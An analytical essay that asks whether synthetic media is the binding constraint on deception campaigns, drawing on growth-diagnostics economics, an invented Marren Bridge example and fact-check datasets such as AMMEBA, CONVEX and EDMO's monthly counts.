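# Is synthetic media the binding constraint on AI-enabled deception campaigns?

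## How deception campaigns use pictures, video and sound

A deception campaign is an organised effort to make many people, or a chosen few, believe something false, for political gain, money or attention. Governments, political operatives, fraudsters and people who earn a living from clicks all run such campaigns. They used pictures long before computers existed. *AMMEBA* (Dufour, Pathak and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the media that appear in fact checks, reprints a 1937 photograph of Stalin beside a later official version from which a retoucher had airbrushed his associate Nikolai Yezhov. Alarm about doctored pictures is also old. *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a 1912 bill to outlaw photo editing without the subject's consent, which failed in the United States Senate.

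The newest tool is the generator, an AI model that produces images, video or audio on request. Its output is called synthetic media. A deepfake is synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The word started on Reddit in late 2017 as a name for face-swapped videos. Generators have improved a lot since then, and many accounts of AI risk assume that further improvement will make deception campaigns much more harmful. But most of the false pictures and videos that people catch are real images or footage with a false caption, which takes no AI to produce. This may not refute the assumption, because forecasting harm from a count of false captions takes several more steps of reasoning.

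### One false claim, illustrated three ways

In an invented example, a country is at war, and a campaign wants people to believe that the enemy bombed the Marren Bridge last night. The bridge is actually undamaged.

Miscaptioned media is authentic images or video presented with a false time, place, identity or meaning. It takes the least effort to produce. For example, someone can find an eight-year-old clip of another bridge collapsing in a flood and post it with the words "Marren Bridge, 4 a.m." Dufour and colleagues call the technique context manipulation and sort cases by whether the false detail is the date, the location, the identity of a person or object, or the circumstances, as when someone presents a celebration as a riot. In one of their examples, the Marina Bay Sands resort in Singapore is presented as a hotel in Nakuru, Kenya. The false caption is often overlaid on the picture,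 so anyone who shares the picture also shares the caption.

With a little more work, the campaign can use an image editor to paint out one span in a genuine photograph of the Marren Bridge and add smoke. The result is edited media, which is authentic material that someone has altered by cutting, slowing, retouching or adding text, without a generative model. Video can be edited too. The Media Manipulation Casebook's *Cheap fake* describes a clip of the American politician Nancy Pelosi that was slowed down in 2020 so that she seemed drunk. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a clip of the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi in which jump cuts removed the word "not", so that he appeared to predict his opponent's victory.

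The campaign can also use a generator to make a ten-second video of the Marren Bridge falling into the water from a typed description, and make it look like shaky phone footage. This video is synthetic media. If the campaign also clones the transport minister's voice to produce a recording of him or her confirming the strike, that recording is a deepfake.

A similar case occurred in November 2026, but with fake footage of a real event. Lead Stories' *FAKE AI-Generated 'Sueta' Video Shows Damage To Kerch Strait Bridge* (2026), a fact check, examined a clip on X of a collapsed arch of the bridge that joins Crimea to Russia. One detection tool put the likelihood of AI-generated or deepfake content at 98.6%, and another found an invisible watermark that identifies output from Google's AI. But Ukraine had attacked the bridge, and its security service reported that one arch and the road span beneath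 it were gone. The old flood clip of the Marren Bridge, by contrast, is real footage used to support a false claim. The authenticity of a picture and the truth of the claim it supports therefore need separate checks.

The kinds can also overlap. In August 2026 people shared a video of an F-16 bombing a dam and claimed that the bombing had caused a flash flood in Nepal. *FAKE Video Does NOT Show F-16 Causing Nepal Floods* (Lead Stories, 2026) traced the video to May, three months before the flood, and found an AI watermark on early copies. Although the clip was reused with a false date, it still counts as synthetic media because miscaptioned media must be authentic. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) defines miscaptioned media the same way.

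Miscaptioned and edited media are together called cheapfakes. Britt Paris and Joan Donovan coined the term, as two words, in *Deepfakes and Cheap Fakes*, a 2019 report for the research institute Data & Society. They applied it to manipulations that need only cheap and accessible software, or none, including Photoshop, lookalikes, changes of speed and footage relabelled as another event. They argued that successful deception had never necessarily required advanced technology. Dufour and colleagues later reserved the word for older, non-AI ways of altering the picture itself, while *Encounters with Visual Misinformation and Labels Across Platforms* (2020) includes miscaptioned images, as Paris and Donovan did. The wider sense is more useful here because it covers everything a deceiver can do without a generator.

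### What else a campaign needs

A clip of a falling bridge has no effect until people see it. Besides supporting media like this, a deception campaign needs a story, accounts or outlets that seem credible, a way to reach many people, and an audience ready to believe or act.

The story in the invented case is that the enemy can strike deep inside the country and the government is hiding it. Media supports the story, though plain text is sometimes enough. Somebody then has to publish it, and the choice of publisher affects whether people believe it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that it had stopped Iranian operatives who were placing almost 100 fabricated news stories, under the names of seven imaginary reporters, in small and medium-sized outlets around the world (Ahmed, 2026, *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*). The operatives used ChatGPT to invent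 the reporters and write the stories, which got their credibility from the outlets that printed them.

Reach is how many people see an item and how often they see it. A campaign can buy reach with advertising, build up followers over years, or get it free if a recommendation algorithm or a celebrity picks the item up. The last factor is the audience. People who already think their government lies about the war will believe the Marren Bridge story more easily than people who drove across the bridge this morning. Sometimes a campaign also needs its audience to act on that belief by staying home on election day, selling shares or sending money.

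A better image or video generator improves a campaign's supporting media, and it can affect reach or credibility only through that improvement. A language model can affect them in other ways, because it can also write the reporters' biographies, the replies and the private messages.

### Five ways it could go wrong

People who worry about generative AI and deception have several different dangers in mind, and evidence against one of them may leave another untouched.

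- In a flood of fakes, the cost of producing each item falls so far that campaigns publish enough of them to drown out true reports.
- One decisive fake could do its damage alone, by reaching people at a critical moment before anyone can debunk it. An image of a bombed Pentagon set off a stock-market sell-off in 2023, though the market quickly recovered, as Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Propaganda*, note.
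- Personalised persuasion means fitting the message to each target, or holding a conversation with them. Bayar (2026), in *Political Campaigns Are Using Generative AI for Conversations with Voters*, warns that campaign chatbots may give voters false information, or promises the campaign does not endorse.
- Impersonation of a known person exploits the trust that a target already has in a president, an employer or a daughter. Before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, a robocall in a clone of President Biden's voice asked people not to vote.
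- General loss of trust in evidence needs no particular fake to succeed. Once people know that a generator could have produced any recording, someone caught on a genuine one can dismiss it as fake, and what that person gains is the liar's dividend.

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) sorts the fears found in articles and social media posts into three groups, that misinformation will become more plentiful, better in quality and more personalised. It excludes chatbots' unintentional errors and treats the liar's dividend as part of the worry about quality.

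### The argument from cheapfakes

The case for calm about generators has five premises, of which the last two are also conclusions from what comes before them.

1. Most observed visual misinformation is authentic media with false context.
2. What fact-checkers and researchers observe reflects what does harm.
3. Deceivers have adequate substitutes for synthetic media, so its supply does not limit them.
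4. Better generators therefore add little harm.
5. Detecting synthetic media therefore deserves less priority than other measures.

Miscaptioned media was the most common category in two large counts relevant to premise 1. Dufour and colleagues had raters review about 136,000 fact checks. Chrysidis and colleagues classified more than 150,000 pairs of posts and corrections from Community Notes, the system on X in which users write and rate corrections to misleading posts.

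Harm can't be inferred from a count of items without premise 2. Dufour and colleagues openly make a similar assumption. They presume that fact checks sample false claims "at least somewhat in proportion to their impact or harm", because of fact-checkers' experience and diligence. They also state that their study does not measure how effective the different manipulations are.

Premise 3 is about what deceivers could do rather than what they do. A substitute is another way to get the same result, such as using the old flood clip instead of the generated one. The fullest support comes from Kapoor and Narayanan, who reviewed all 78 uses of AI in the 2024 elections that the magazine WIRED had collected worldwide. In 39 they found no intent to deceive. Some candidates used AI to translate speeches, for instance, and Venezuelan journalists used AI avatars to escape retribution. For each of the other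 39, they estimated what similar content would cost without AI, using a Photoshop expert, a video editor or a voice actor, and no estimate exceeded a few hundred dollars. Simon and Altay, in *Generative AI and elections*, add that one reason crude substitutes suffice is that people who consume false stories mostly want support for a narrative they already hold, so a picture out of context is "good enough".

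Premise 4 concerns marginal harm, which is the harm that occurs with a better generator minus the harm that would have occurred without it. If the campaign against the Marren Bridge would have posted the flood clip anyway, to the same people and with the same result, the generated clip causes no marginal harm. Simon, Altay and Mercier reach a similar conclusion by looking at audiences. Most people see very little misinformation and a great deal of ordinary news, which generative AI may also improve. They estimate that AI would have to raise the appeal of misleading content by 20 to 100 times as much as it raises the appeal of reliable content before misinformation gained the advantage.

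Premise 5 is advice based on the points above. A detector is software that judges whether an item is synthetic, and a perfect one would correctly pass the flood clip as authentic. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather focus on the demand for misinformation and on institutions, including a press that has lost much of its revenue. Simon, Altay and Mercier want to strengthen journalism and trust in reliable news, though they also expect journalists to need new norms for disclosing AI use and establishing where content came from. Premise 5 doesn't follow from premise 4 alone, because it compares measures and so also depends on what the alternatives cost and how well they work.

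### Who accepts it and who does not

Kapoor and Narayanan, and Simon and his co-authors, find the argument broadly persuasive for elections but acknowledge its limits. Kapoor and Narayanan exclude financial scams, where they accept that more sophisticated videos could convince more victims. They also regard non-consensual sexual images and the liar's dividend as real dangers, but outside their subject. They think their analysis of demand fits best in close, polarised races where voters already have all the misinformation they want. Simon, Altay and Mercier rely mostly on evidence from rich democracies. They argue that the liar's dividend depends more on partisanship and prior trust than on technology. Donald Trump, for example, questioned the authenticity of the "Access Hollywood" tape years before today's generators existed.

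*Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes* (Wack, Walker and colleagues, 2025) gives the sceptics some support. In a sample of 70 political deepfakes from the 2024 US presidential election, 78.3% were openly unrealistic, such as flattering fantasies and insulting jokes, and only 11.6% were both realistic and hostile. The researchers do not conclude that the unrealistic ones are harmless, since a joke can change how people feel about a candidate without fooling anyone.

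Daepp and colleagues, who interviewed 72 people in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, officials, influencers and political consultants, agree that deepfakes have been rarer than people feared. They conclude that creators held back because they feared legal trouble and damage to their reputations, and that social context decided whether content caught on. In their account, these factors mattered more than the technology's quality and cost or the difficulty of distribution. Foreign operations, however, have less reason to fear local courts or damage to their reputations. Daepp and colleagues think the main risk is that AI makes campaigns more efficient, by letting them work in more languages and formats and vary their posts enough to escape detection.

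In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) argue that the claim that political misinformation is not an AI problem is as hasty as the earlier panic. They tried to build a comprehensive archive of AI in political communication but ended up with 71 examples, partly because platforms give researchers so little access. Data from Community Notes pose a more specific problem for premise 2, because Chrysidis and colleagues found that AI-generated items were over-represented among the posts that drew the most engagement.

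Others reject the conclusion outright. The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026) relays an analysis by the legal journal Just Security that describes AI-driven disinformation as a growing danger to the American midterm elections. Ahmed, whose team at the Brennan Center tested how readily chatbots produce false election images, wants voters and companies to act quickly to detect and stop such material, which is close to the opposite of premise 5. Frances Haugen, the Facebook whistleblower, says that an information operation can now have "quality that was impossible in 2016 for super, super cheap". China's state news agency, Xinhua, quotes her in *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026), which also reports the Wesleyan Media Project's count of political advertisements that used AI. The project found 220 in the 2026 campaign, worth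 more than 137 million dollars, compared with 50,000 dollars in the 2024 cycle, from which Kapoor and Narayanan drew their 78 cases.

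## What makes one input the binding constraint

Premise 3 of the argument from cheapfakes is that the supply of synthetic media does not limit deceivers. In economic terms, synthetic media is not the binding constraint. An input is a binding constraint if more of it would increase a campaign's effect while the other inputs stay fixed. The increase from one more unit, measured in views, votes or stolen money, is the input's shadow price, which is zero for an input that does not bind.

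The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review of research on general-purpose AI, found no consensus among experts on whether producing more realistic fakes at scale would make manipulation campaigns more effective, or whether distribution is the key bottleneck.

### One week of a campaign

Suppose the people spreading the Marren Bridge story make 100 items a week. Their accounts can push only 20 of them, because the platform suspends accounts that post more, and each pushed item gets 5,000 views. The other 80 items go unused. Total views are 5,000 times the smaller of two numbers, items made and items the accounts can push:

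views = 5,000 × min(100, 20) = 100,000

Suppose a new generator triples production to 300 items. The accounts can still push only 20, so the campaign still gets 100,000 views. If the campaign instead acquires enough accounts to push 40 items, views double to 200,000. The shadow price of another item is therefore zero, while the capacity to push one more item has a shadow price of 5,000 views.

The example leaves out two ways the generator could still help. First, it assumes that every item does equally well, but a campaign with 300 items can pick a better 20 than a campaign with 100. Daepp and colleagues point out that content farms, which build audiences to sell advertising or the audience itself, can use AI to test a wider variety of messages on different users. Second, the example ignores how good the items are. If better clips drew 6,000 views each, the same 20 slots would bring in 120,000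 views. Quality would then have a positive shadow price even though quantity had none, so evidence that campaigns already have plenty of material does not settle whether more convincing material would help them.

### Used, necessary and expensive inputs

The best-known application of the idea is in development economics. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) asked why some countries had grown so slowly after long lists of reforms. They advised governments, which can push through only so many changes, to relax the most binding constraint first. In their model, each distortion in the economy, such as a tax or a failing market, has a multiplier, which is the welfare a country would gain directly from slightly reducing that distortion. The multiplier is zero where the distortion does not bind. Reform also has side effects on other distortions, which may be harmful and are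 hard to predict. This is one reason they look for the largest multiplier, where the direct gain is most likely to outweigh the side effects.

Easing the largest distortion in an economy may not bring the largest gain. A country may tax foreign borrowing heavily, but abolishing the tax would do little if the country has few projects worth borrowing for. People make a similar mistake about deception campaigns when they assume the most conspicuous input is the binding constraint.

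Heavy use of an input is a poor guide to whether it is the binding constraint. Every item in the Marren Bridge campaign has a caption, but nobody would expect more captions to help. Old footage may be common in campaigns because it is easy to find.

A necessary input is not always the binding constraint. The campaign would get no views without any items, but the 101st item is worthless to it, because a shadow price measures the value of one more unit, not of the whole supply. Schooling is a real example. Santos and Hani, in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, report that average schooling in the developing world rose from two years in 1950 to seven in 2010 without, on average, raising income per head. By 2005, Ghana's schooling was not far below France's 1995 level, but its income per head stagnated. Thailand made less progress in schooling, yet its economy boomed.

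Schooling may have failed to help because these countries lacked something else, or because more years in school did not always mean more skill. Santos and Hani also cite a study of ten developing countries. In six of them, at least half of the young adults who had finished primary school could not read a few sentences without help. If many clumsy AI clips changed nobody's mind, there would be a similar doubt, because convincing clips might still have worked.

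Cost is more informative, but only when money is what limits a campaign. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it. If a campaign has $10,000 and each item costs $10 to make and $90 to distribute, it can afford 100 items. Free generation would raise that to 111, whereas halving the cost of distribution would raise it to about 182. A campaign with money to spare can still be limited by something it can't buy enough of.

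In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) estimated that chatbots cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they found ordinary campaigning much easier to scale, because it is hard to get large numbers of voters to talk to a political chatbot. *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023) modelled only the cost of producing text, and its author warned that some operations may spend more on fake accounts and on finding channels. We therefore can't infer from savings on text alone how much more such an operation would achieve.

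### When old footage will do

A campaign can be short of media without specifically needing synthetic media. Suppose the campaign's accounts can push 20 items but it has only ten. Media is then the binding constraint, and each extra item would add 5,000 views. A generator could supply the missing ten, but so could someone who spends an afternoon searching for old footage of floods and collapsing bridges.

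If an old clip also draws 5,000 views, a campaign that loses the generator loses an afternoon but no views. If an old clip draws only 4,000, the generated one adds 1,000. The value of synthetic media is how much more it achieves than the next best substitute, after allowing for the time and money each takes. That difference depends on the claim. There is plenty of footage of collapsing bridges, but there may be no recording of the transport minister that could pass for confirmation of the strike. Premise 3 therefore depends on how often old footage is good enough, which has to be determined from experiments and cases.

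### Two readings of low use

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* supports its view that AI manipulation is not yet widespread by citing a finding that only around 1% of content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. This figure is evidence about how common synthetic media is, but much weaker evidence about whether it is the binding constraint. Deceivers may use little synthetic media because they don't need it, or because they want it but can't get any that is good enough. Better generators would be expected to increase deception only in the second case.

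Hausmann and colleagues faced the same difficulty with Brazil and El Salvador. Both countries saved and invested little in the 1990s, and both grew slowly despite large reforms, but a shortage of savings was holding back only Brazil. Brazil had more ideas for investment than money to fund them, paid a real overnight interest rate of over 30% in 1998, and borrowed abroad until lenders feared it would go bankrupt. El Salvador's interest rates were among the lowest in the region, and its banks had so much spare cash that they lent to firms in neighbouring countries.

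Remittances, the money that migrants send home, then grew to 17.6% of El Salvador's GDP by 2002. If savings had been the binding constraint, investment should have risen. Instead, domestic saving fell by almost as much as remittances rose, and total investment barely changed. Hausmann and colleagues concluded that the country lacked profitable things to invest in.

Better generators give deception campaigns more of one input, as remittances gave El Salvador more savings. Low use of synthetic media could mean that deceivers are short of it or that they don't need it, and we can tell which only when it becomes both cheap and good, as it increasingly has. If they were short of it, their campaigns should then deceive more people or take more money, whereas if they didn't need it, little should change beyond the kind of media they post.

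The Salvadoran case also shows why to measure the number of people deceived rather than the share of false posts that use synthetic media. Remittances displaced domestic saving, and generated clips could displace old footage in the same way, because typing a description is easier than searching an archive. The share would then rise steeply while the number of people deceived stayed the same. So neither a rising share nor a low one is good evidence of whether synthetic media is the binding constraint.

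Low use can also come from the fear of legal trouble and lost reputation that Daepp and colleagues found among creators. Cheaper generators would not remove this fear, and its effects can be mistaken for sensitivity to price. Indian fact-checkers saw use of ElevenLabs' voice-cloning software drop after the company introduced a fee of one dollar a month. Daepp and colleagues attribute the drop to the payment accounts, which tied each user to an identity. They also observe that sexual deepfakes and scam advertisements did spread widely, and argue that the people behind them have less to fear from exposure or are already breaking the law.

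### Constraints that differ, move and combine

The binding constraint can differ from one campaign to another. A political party with money can get around limits on distribution. According to Daepp and colleagues, parties hire influencers, pay content farms for posts and message people directly on encrypted platforms. Such a party may have all the reach it wants and lack only a convincing recording of its opponent. A teenager with an excellent generator and 40 followers can make the recording but lacks an audience. A fraudster who telephones one victim hardly needs reach.

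The binding constraint can also change. If the Marren Bridge campaign keeps adding accounts until they can push 150 items a week, it still has only 100 items to push, which get 500,000 views. More accounts would then add no views, but each additional item would add 5,000. The generator that was useless to the campaign at 20 slots would now be very useful.

Something similar happened in the Dominican Republic, where modest reforms in the early 1990s set off a decade of fast growth led by tourism, factories assembling goods for export, and remittances. The banks grew faster than the government's ability to supervise them, and a banking crisis ended the boom in 2002. Rescuing the banks added more than a fifth of GDP to the public debt. Hausmann and colleagues draw the general lesson that the shadow prices of other constraints rise as an economy grows. Evidence that generators add little today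 therefore holds only while the other inputs stay roughly as scarce as they are now. If AI made it much easier to run networks of believable accounts, supporting media could become the binding constraint without any improvement in image or video quality.

Often each input raises the value of the others, and then several can limit a campaign at once, not only the scarcest as in the example so far. Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Suppose that 100,000 people see the bridge story and 2% believe it, which makes 2,000 believers. Doubling either the audience or the share who believe gives 4,000, and doubling both gives 8,000, so neither input has a shadow price of zero. An extra percentage point of belief would add 1,000 believers for this campaign, but 10,000 for a broadcaster with a million viewers. If better generators do make false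 stories more believable, campaigns that already have a large audience have the most to gain.

In such cases it is more useful to ask which input would add most for a given cost than to look for a single binding constraint. Santos and Hani say that whether skills are the constraint must be judged relative to the other inputs. Critics of growth diagnostics have made related points, which Lippolis (2022) reviews in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*. The economist Rodriguez asked why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two. Aghion and Durlauf objected that the method cannot handle a factor when both supply and demand for it are lacking. Their objection matters here because a campaign might have both poor generators and an audience uninterested in its story. Better generators alone would then achieve nothing, and an observer might wrongly conclude that better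 generators could never help.

### Evidence that would settle it

Economists look for several symptoms of a binding constraint at once. *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) gives the method a Bayesian form, in which a symptom counts only to the extent that it is more likely under one diagnosis than another. A low share of synthetic media is weak evidence by this standard. Lippolis lists the paper's four signs that a constraint binds: its shadow price is high, changes in it affect the outcome, people try to get around it, and those who depend on it least tend to thrive.

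The market for fake accounts offers an example of a price signal. An index reported by the University of Cambridge put the average price of verifying an account by text message at $4.93 in Japan, $0.26 in the United States and $0.10 in the United Kingdom over the year to July 2025. Prices for fake Telegram and WhatsApp accounts appeared to spike in countries about to hold national elections, which suggests that influence operations were bidding for them. A similar spike in the price of convincing fakes would be some evidence that synthetic media is the binding constraint. The low British price suggests that bare accounts are not scarce there, though a new account has no followers or credibility.

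Attempts to get around a constraint are harder to interpret, because deceivers work around more than one. The technologists Daepp and colleagues interviewed ran open-source models on their own machines to avoid the safeguards in commercial tools, while political campaigns paid to get around limits on distribution. Each input seems scarce for somebody, so it matters where the money and effort go.

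The last of the four signs is ambiguous. If the most successful campaigns rely on old footage, synthetic media could be useless, but it could also be scarce, which would give an advantage to campaigns that can do without it. The useful comparison is between campaigns that can support their story with real footage and campaigns that need fabricated footage.

A change in the generator could be the most informative evidence if the other inputs stayed the same, but they rarely do. Platforms change their rules, and language models improve alongside image and video models, so a simple before-and-after comparison may attribute the effects of these other changes to the generator. Experiments that hold the claim and the audience fixed avoid this problem, but we learn less from them about real campaigns.

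| What to observe | Counts for synthetic media binding | Counts against |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | Campaigns pay a lot for convincing fakes, and more before elections | Convincing fakes are cheap, while campaigns bid up the price of accounts and influencers |
| A cheaper or better generator | More people believe, vote or pay as the campaign wants, with the same accounts and budget | Synthetic items replace old footage and the campaign's effect stays the same |
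| Loss of access to a generator | The campaign's effect falls until it finds another | The campaign goes back to old or edited footage and does as well as before |
| Workarounds | Campaigns put money and effort into impersonators or their own AI models | Campaigns put money and effort into reach and credibility |
| The same claim shown to similar people | The synthetic version persuades more of them than the miscaptioned one | Both versions persuade about as many |
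| Which campaigns succeed | Those that need a fabrication lag behind, and catch up as generators improve | Success follows the size and trust of the audience, whatever media the campaign uses |

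## How much observed visual misinformation uses real footage

Premise 1 of the argument from cheapfakes is that most observed visual misinformation is authentic media presented in a false context. Early counts supported it. Scott Brennen, Felix Simon and colleagues sampled fact checks from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020 and found no deepfakes. According to Dufour and colleagues' summary of that study, a significant part of the false claims that relied on media put it in a false context, and far fewer altered the media. But few people could make a convincing fake with AI in 2020, so the premise needs newer evidence.

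### Fact checks up to November 2023

The largest baseline is the survey by Dufour and colleagues. They collected English-language fact checks from 166 websites, with the most coming from Snopes and PolitiFact. They then trained 83 people in India and the United States to describe the media in each fact check. These raters worked for 147 days on average and made about 6,000 judgements each. They had to accept the fact checks as true rather than investigate the claims themselves.

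In the first stage, raters reviewed 135,838 fact checks and recorded whether each claim relied on media, meaning that it would lose its sense, its evidence or much of its force without the picture, video or sound. In recent years, about 80% of claims did. In later stages, raters examined images in more detail if they could still open the original post or an archived copy. In the largest of these stages, they described more than 32,000 claim-image pairs.

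The raters sorted the images into three kinds, which can overlap: context manipulations, which rely on a false caption; content manipulations, in which someone has altered or generated the picture; and text-based images, in which the claim is in the words and any picture is decorative. Context manipulations were the most common kind at every point with enough data, and they still made up a majority when collection ended in November 2023. The kinds that take more effort were less common, with content manipulations the least common.

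AI images were a tiny share of content manipulations until early 2023. They then multiplied, around the time a generated picture of Pope Francis in a white puffer jacket went viral, and by the end of the data they were nearly as common as conventional photo edits. Some of the growth may reflect fact-checkers' attention. The average number of fact checks per AI image jumped in early 2023, then fell back to about the level for conventional edits. The survey's shares count each image once, so repeated fact checks of the pope picture did not inflate the AI share, but a general interest in AI stories could have.

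The survey supports premise 1 less strongly than the headline suggests. Its detailed sorting covers mainly images, although video overtook images in 2022 and came to feature in more than 60% of the fact-checked claims that include media. Context manipulations also don't always involve real photographs. In one of the survey's examples, a post passed off a computer visualisation of a temple in West Bengal as the design of a different temple. Raters recorded an image as AI-generated only if the fact check identified it as such, so any AI image that the fact-checker missed went into another category. The last two problems exaggerate the share of authentic media.

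The age of the data is a bigger problem. Dufour and colleagues acknowledge that AI images could have overtaken context manipulations after they stopped collecting data.

### Notes on X up to January 2026

Chrysidis and colleagues cover the next two years with the CONVEX dataset. They started with the about 1.8 million Community Notes from between January 2021 and January 2026 that marked a post as misleading. They kept the notes that mentioned an image or video with words such as "photo" and "footage", and retrieved the posts that were still online. This left 66,135 note-post pairs for images and 86,131 for video.

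The researchers labelled the 152,000 pairs with two automatic methods, since sorting them by hand would have been difficult. The first used keywords in the note, such as "reused photo", "photoshopped" or "AI-generated". The second used Gemma 3, a Google model that handles both text and images, to label each pair based on the post, its media and the note. If the two labels disagreed, the researchers ran Gemma again with the keyword label as a hint and took the majority of the three answers, so Gemma's second answer decided the label.

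| | Miscaptioned | Edited | AI-generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of images | 60.2% | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Share of videos | 75.6% | 9.3% | 12.8% |
| Agreement with hand labels, images | 92% | 95% | 91% |
| Agreement with hand labels, videos | 91% | 88% | 87% |

The agreement figures come from 600 pairs that the researchers checked themselves, 100 for each category of image and video. In a rough worst case based on these figures, 8% of the "miscaptioned" images and 9% of the "miscaptioned" videos belong elsewhere, and no miscaptioned items were put in other categories by mistake. Miscaptioned media would then make up about 55% of the images and 69% of the videos, still a majority of each for the period as a whole.

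A post with two notes counts twice in these shares. AI-generated posts get slightly fewer notes than miscaptioned ones (for video, an average of 1.61 per post compared with 1.85), so counting posts instead of notes would raise the AI share by one or two percentage points.

More importantly, the shares pool several years, during which generators changed enormously. Of the AI-generated images, 1,524 date from 2023, 3,822 from 2024 and 5,520, about half, from 2025. AI's share of the 2025 images depends on how many notes of all kinds users wrote that year. It was about 17%, hardly above the average, if 2025 supplied half of all the image pairs, and 25% if it supplied only a third.

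In the monthly data, miscaptioned media remained the largest category for both images and video throughout, and the volume of edited media was fairly stable. AI-generated media rose steadily and then faster, especially in video. Chrysidis and colleagues observe that the surges often coincided with new tools. Notes about AI images increased when OpenAI gave free users GPT-4o's image generation in April 2025, and notes about AI video spiked after the releases of Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, the video generators from OpenAI and Google. The timing suggests that the new tools led to more AI posts, but the people who write notes may also have become more suspicious.

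### How 14% can become 1%

CONVEX contains about 21,800 AI-generated images and videos, which make up 14% of its visual items but only 1.2% of the 1.8 million notes that the researchers started from. The latter figure is close to the 1% of flagged content that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites.

The two percentages differ so much because most of the 1.8 million notes did not enter the visual dataset. Many concern plain-text claims, and others concern posts that have since disappeared. The lower figure helps show how much of all misinformation involves AI pictures and video. It has little bearing on premise 1, which compares synthetic media with other false pictures and video. A low AI share of all flagged posts is therefore not evidence that old footage predominates.

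### European fact checks up to October 2026

More recent figures come from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), an EU-funded body. Its network of fact-checkers reports each month what share of its articles involve AI. EDMO's *AI-GENERATED DISINFORMATION HITS A NEW RECORD IN OCTOBER AS INFORMATION INTEGRITY CRUMBLES* (2025) reported a record for October 2025. The share was 14% in November and 16% in December, by EDMO's count, and reached 20% in January and March 2026, according to Jornal Económico's *Notícias falsas criadas ou manipuladas com IA continuam a aumentar* (2026).

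The figure then fell in April and May, according to RTP's *IA volta a ser muito utilizada para desinformar* (2026), and rose four percentage points in June, according to EDMO's *FIFA WORLD CUP 2026* (2026). The July count comes from Jornal Económico's *Desinformação criada com recurso à IA volta a aumentar* (2026), and the September count from EDMO's *AFTER CEUTA, DISINFORMATION FUELS RACISM AND RELIGIOUS INTOLERANCE* (2026). The latest figure, for October, appears in IDMO's *Le proteste in Francia e in Italia alimentano la disinformazione xenofoba* (2026), a monthly report from EDMO's Italian counterpart.

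| Month | Share of fact checks involving AI | Count |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 14% | |
| December 2025 | 16% | |
| January 2026 | 20% | |
| March 2026 | 20% | |
| May 2026 | about 11% | |
| June 2026 | 15% | 210 of 1,361 |
| July 2026 | 18% | 253 of 1,397 |
| August 2026 | lower than in September | |
| September 2026 | 15% | 235 of 1,525 |
| October 2026 | 18% | |

The share almost halved between March and May 2026, although generators did not get worse over that period. With about 1,400 fact checks a month, chance alone would usually move a 15% share by no more than about two points. The number of contributing organisations also changes (from 30 in July to 35 in September, for example), and changes in who contributes could account for some of the movement.

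News events probably account for more. EDMO attributes the June increase to a trend for AI-generated clips of football fans, often sexualised, during the men's World Cup. The August drop coincided with a migration crisis in Ceuta, a Spanish city on the North African coast. False claims about immigration made up about 22% of that month's fact checks across the network. IDMO's *La crisi di Ceuta porta la disinformazione sull’immigrazione a un nuovo record* (2026) reports that their share in Italy rose by 20 points to 26.9%. A crisis that produces plenty of dramatic real footage may reduce demand for synthetic footage, though one month is weak evidence for that.

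Dufour and colleagues looked for this kind of effect in their data and found little sign that major events changed the mix of media types. Their data ended soon after AI images became common, so there was less variety in media types for events to affect.

### What the other 82% contains

In October 2026, 82% of the network's fact checks did not involve AI, but many of these concerned claims that need no picture rather than miscaptioned media. In June, for example, fact-checkers checked a false story that gold extraction had caused an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and an invented confession by the former German chancellor Angela Merkel that she had "deliberately flooded" her country with immigrants. EDMO's monthly total includes such cases alongside false captions, edited pictures and everything else the network checks.

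We can make a rough correction by assuming that 80% of the fact-checked claims relied on media, as in the survey by Dufour and colleagues, and that these included all the AI cases. AI's share of media claims in October would then have been 22.5%. The remaining media claims used either miscaptioned or edited media. In CONVEX, miscaptioned media accounts for about 72% of the images and 89% of the videos that are not AI-generated. If the same proportions hold for European fact checks, miscaptioned media made up between 56% and 69% of all their media claims, depending on the balance of images and video.

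In Italy, however, IDMO found AI-generated content in 42 of 133 fact checks in October (31.6%), the second-highest share since its monitoring began. After the same correction, AI-generated content makes up about 40% of media claims and miscaptioned media 44% to 54%. Three Italian newsrooms produced all 133 articles, so their choice of stories could explain some of the gap between Italy and the rest of Europe. The correction also uses proportions from other years and another platform. Still, the corrected figures suggest that premise 1 probably holds for the EU as a whole but may already be false in Italy.

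The argument that deceivers can manage without generators is stronger if it counts all cheapfakes, including edited pictures, rather than miscaptioned media alone. Even in Italy, about 60% of media claims would not involve AI on these assumptions. Premise 1 as stated, however, covers only authentic media.

### Tallies from elections

Tallies of election misinformation usually compare AI-generated content with cheapfakes of every kind. Kapoor and Narayanan cite several from 2024. The News Literacy Project, an American non-profit, found cheapfakes seven times as often as AI-generated content in the misinformation it collected about the US election. One Indian fact-checking organisation reviewed roughly ten times as many cheapfakes and conventional edits as deepfakes, and in Bangladesh the ratio was more than twenty to one.

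At a ratio of seven to one, AI accounts for one item in eight, or 12.5%, close to the 14% in CONVEX. The Indian and Bangladeshi ratios are harder to compare with CONVEX because they count deepfakes, leaving out generated scenes that show no real person.

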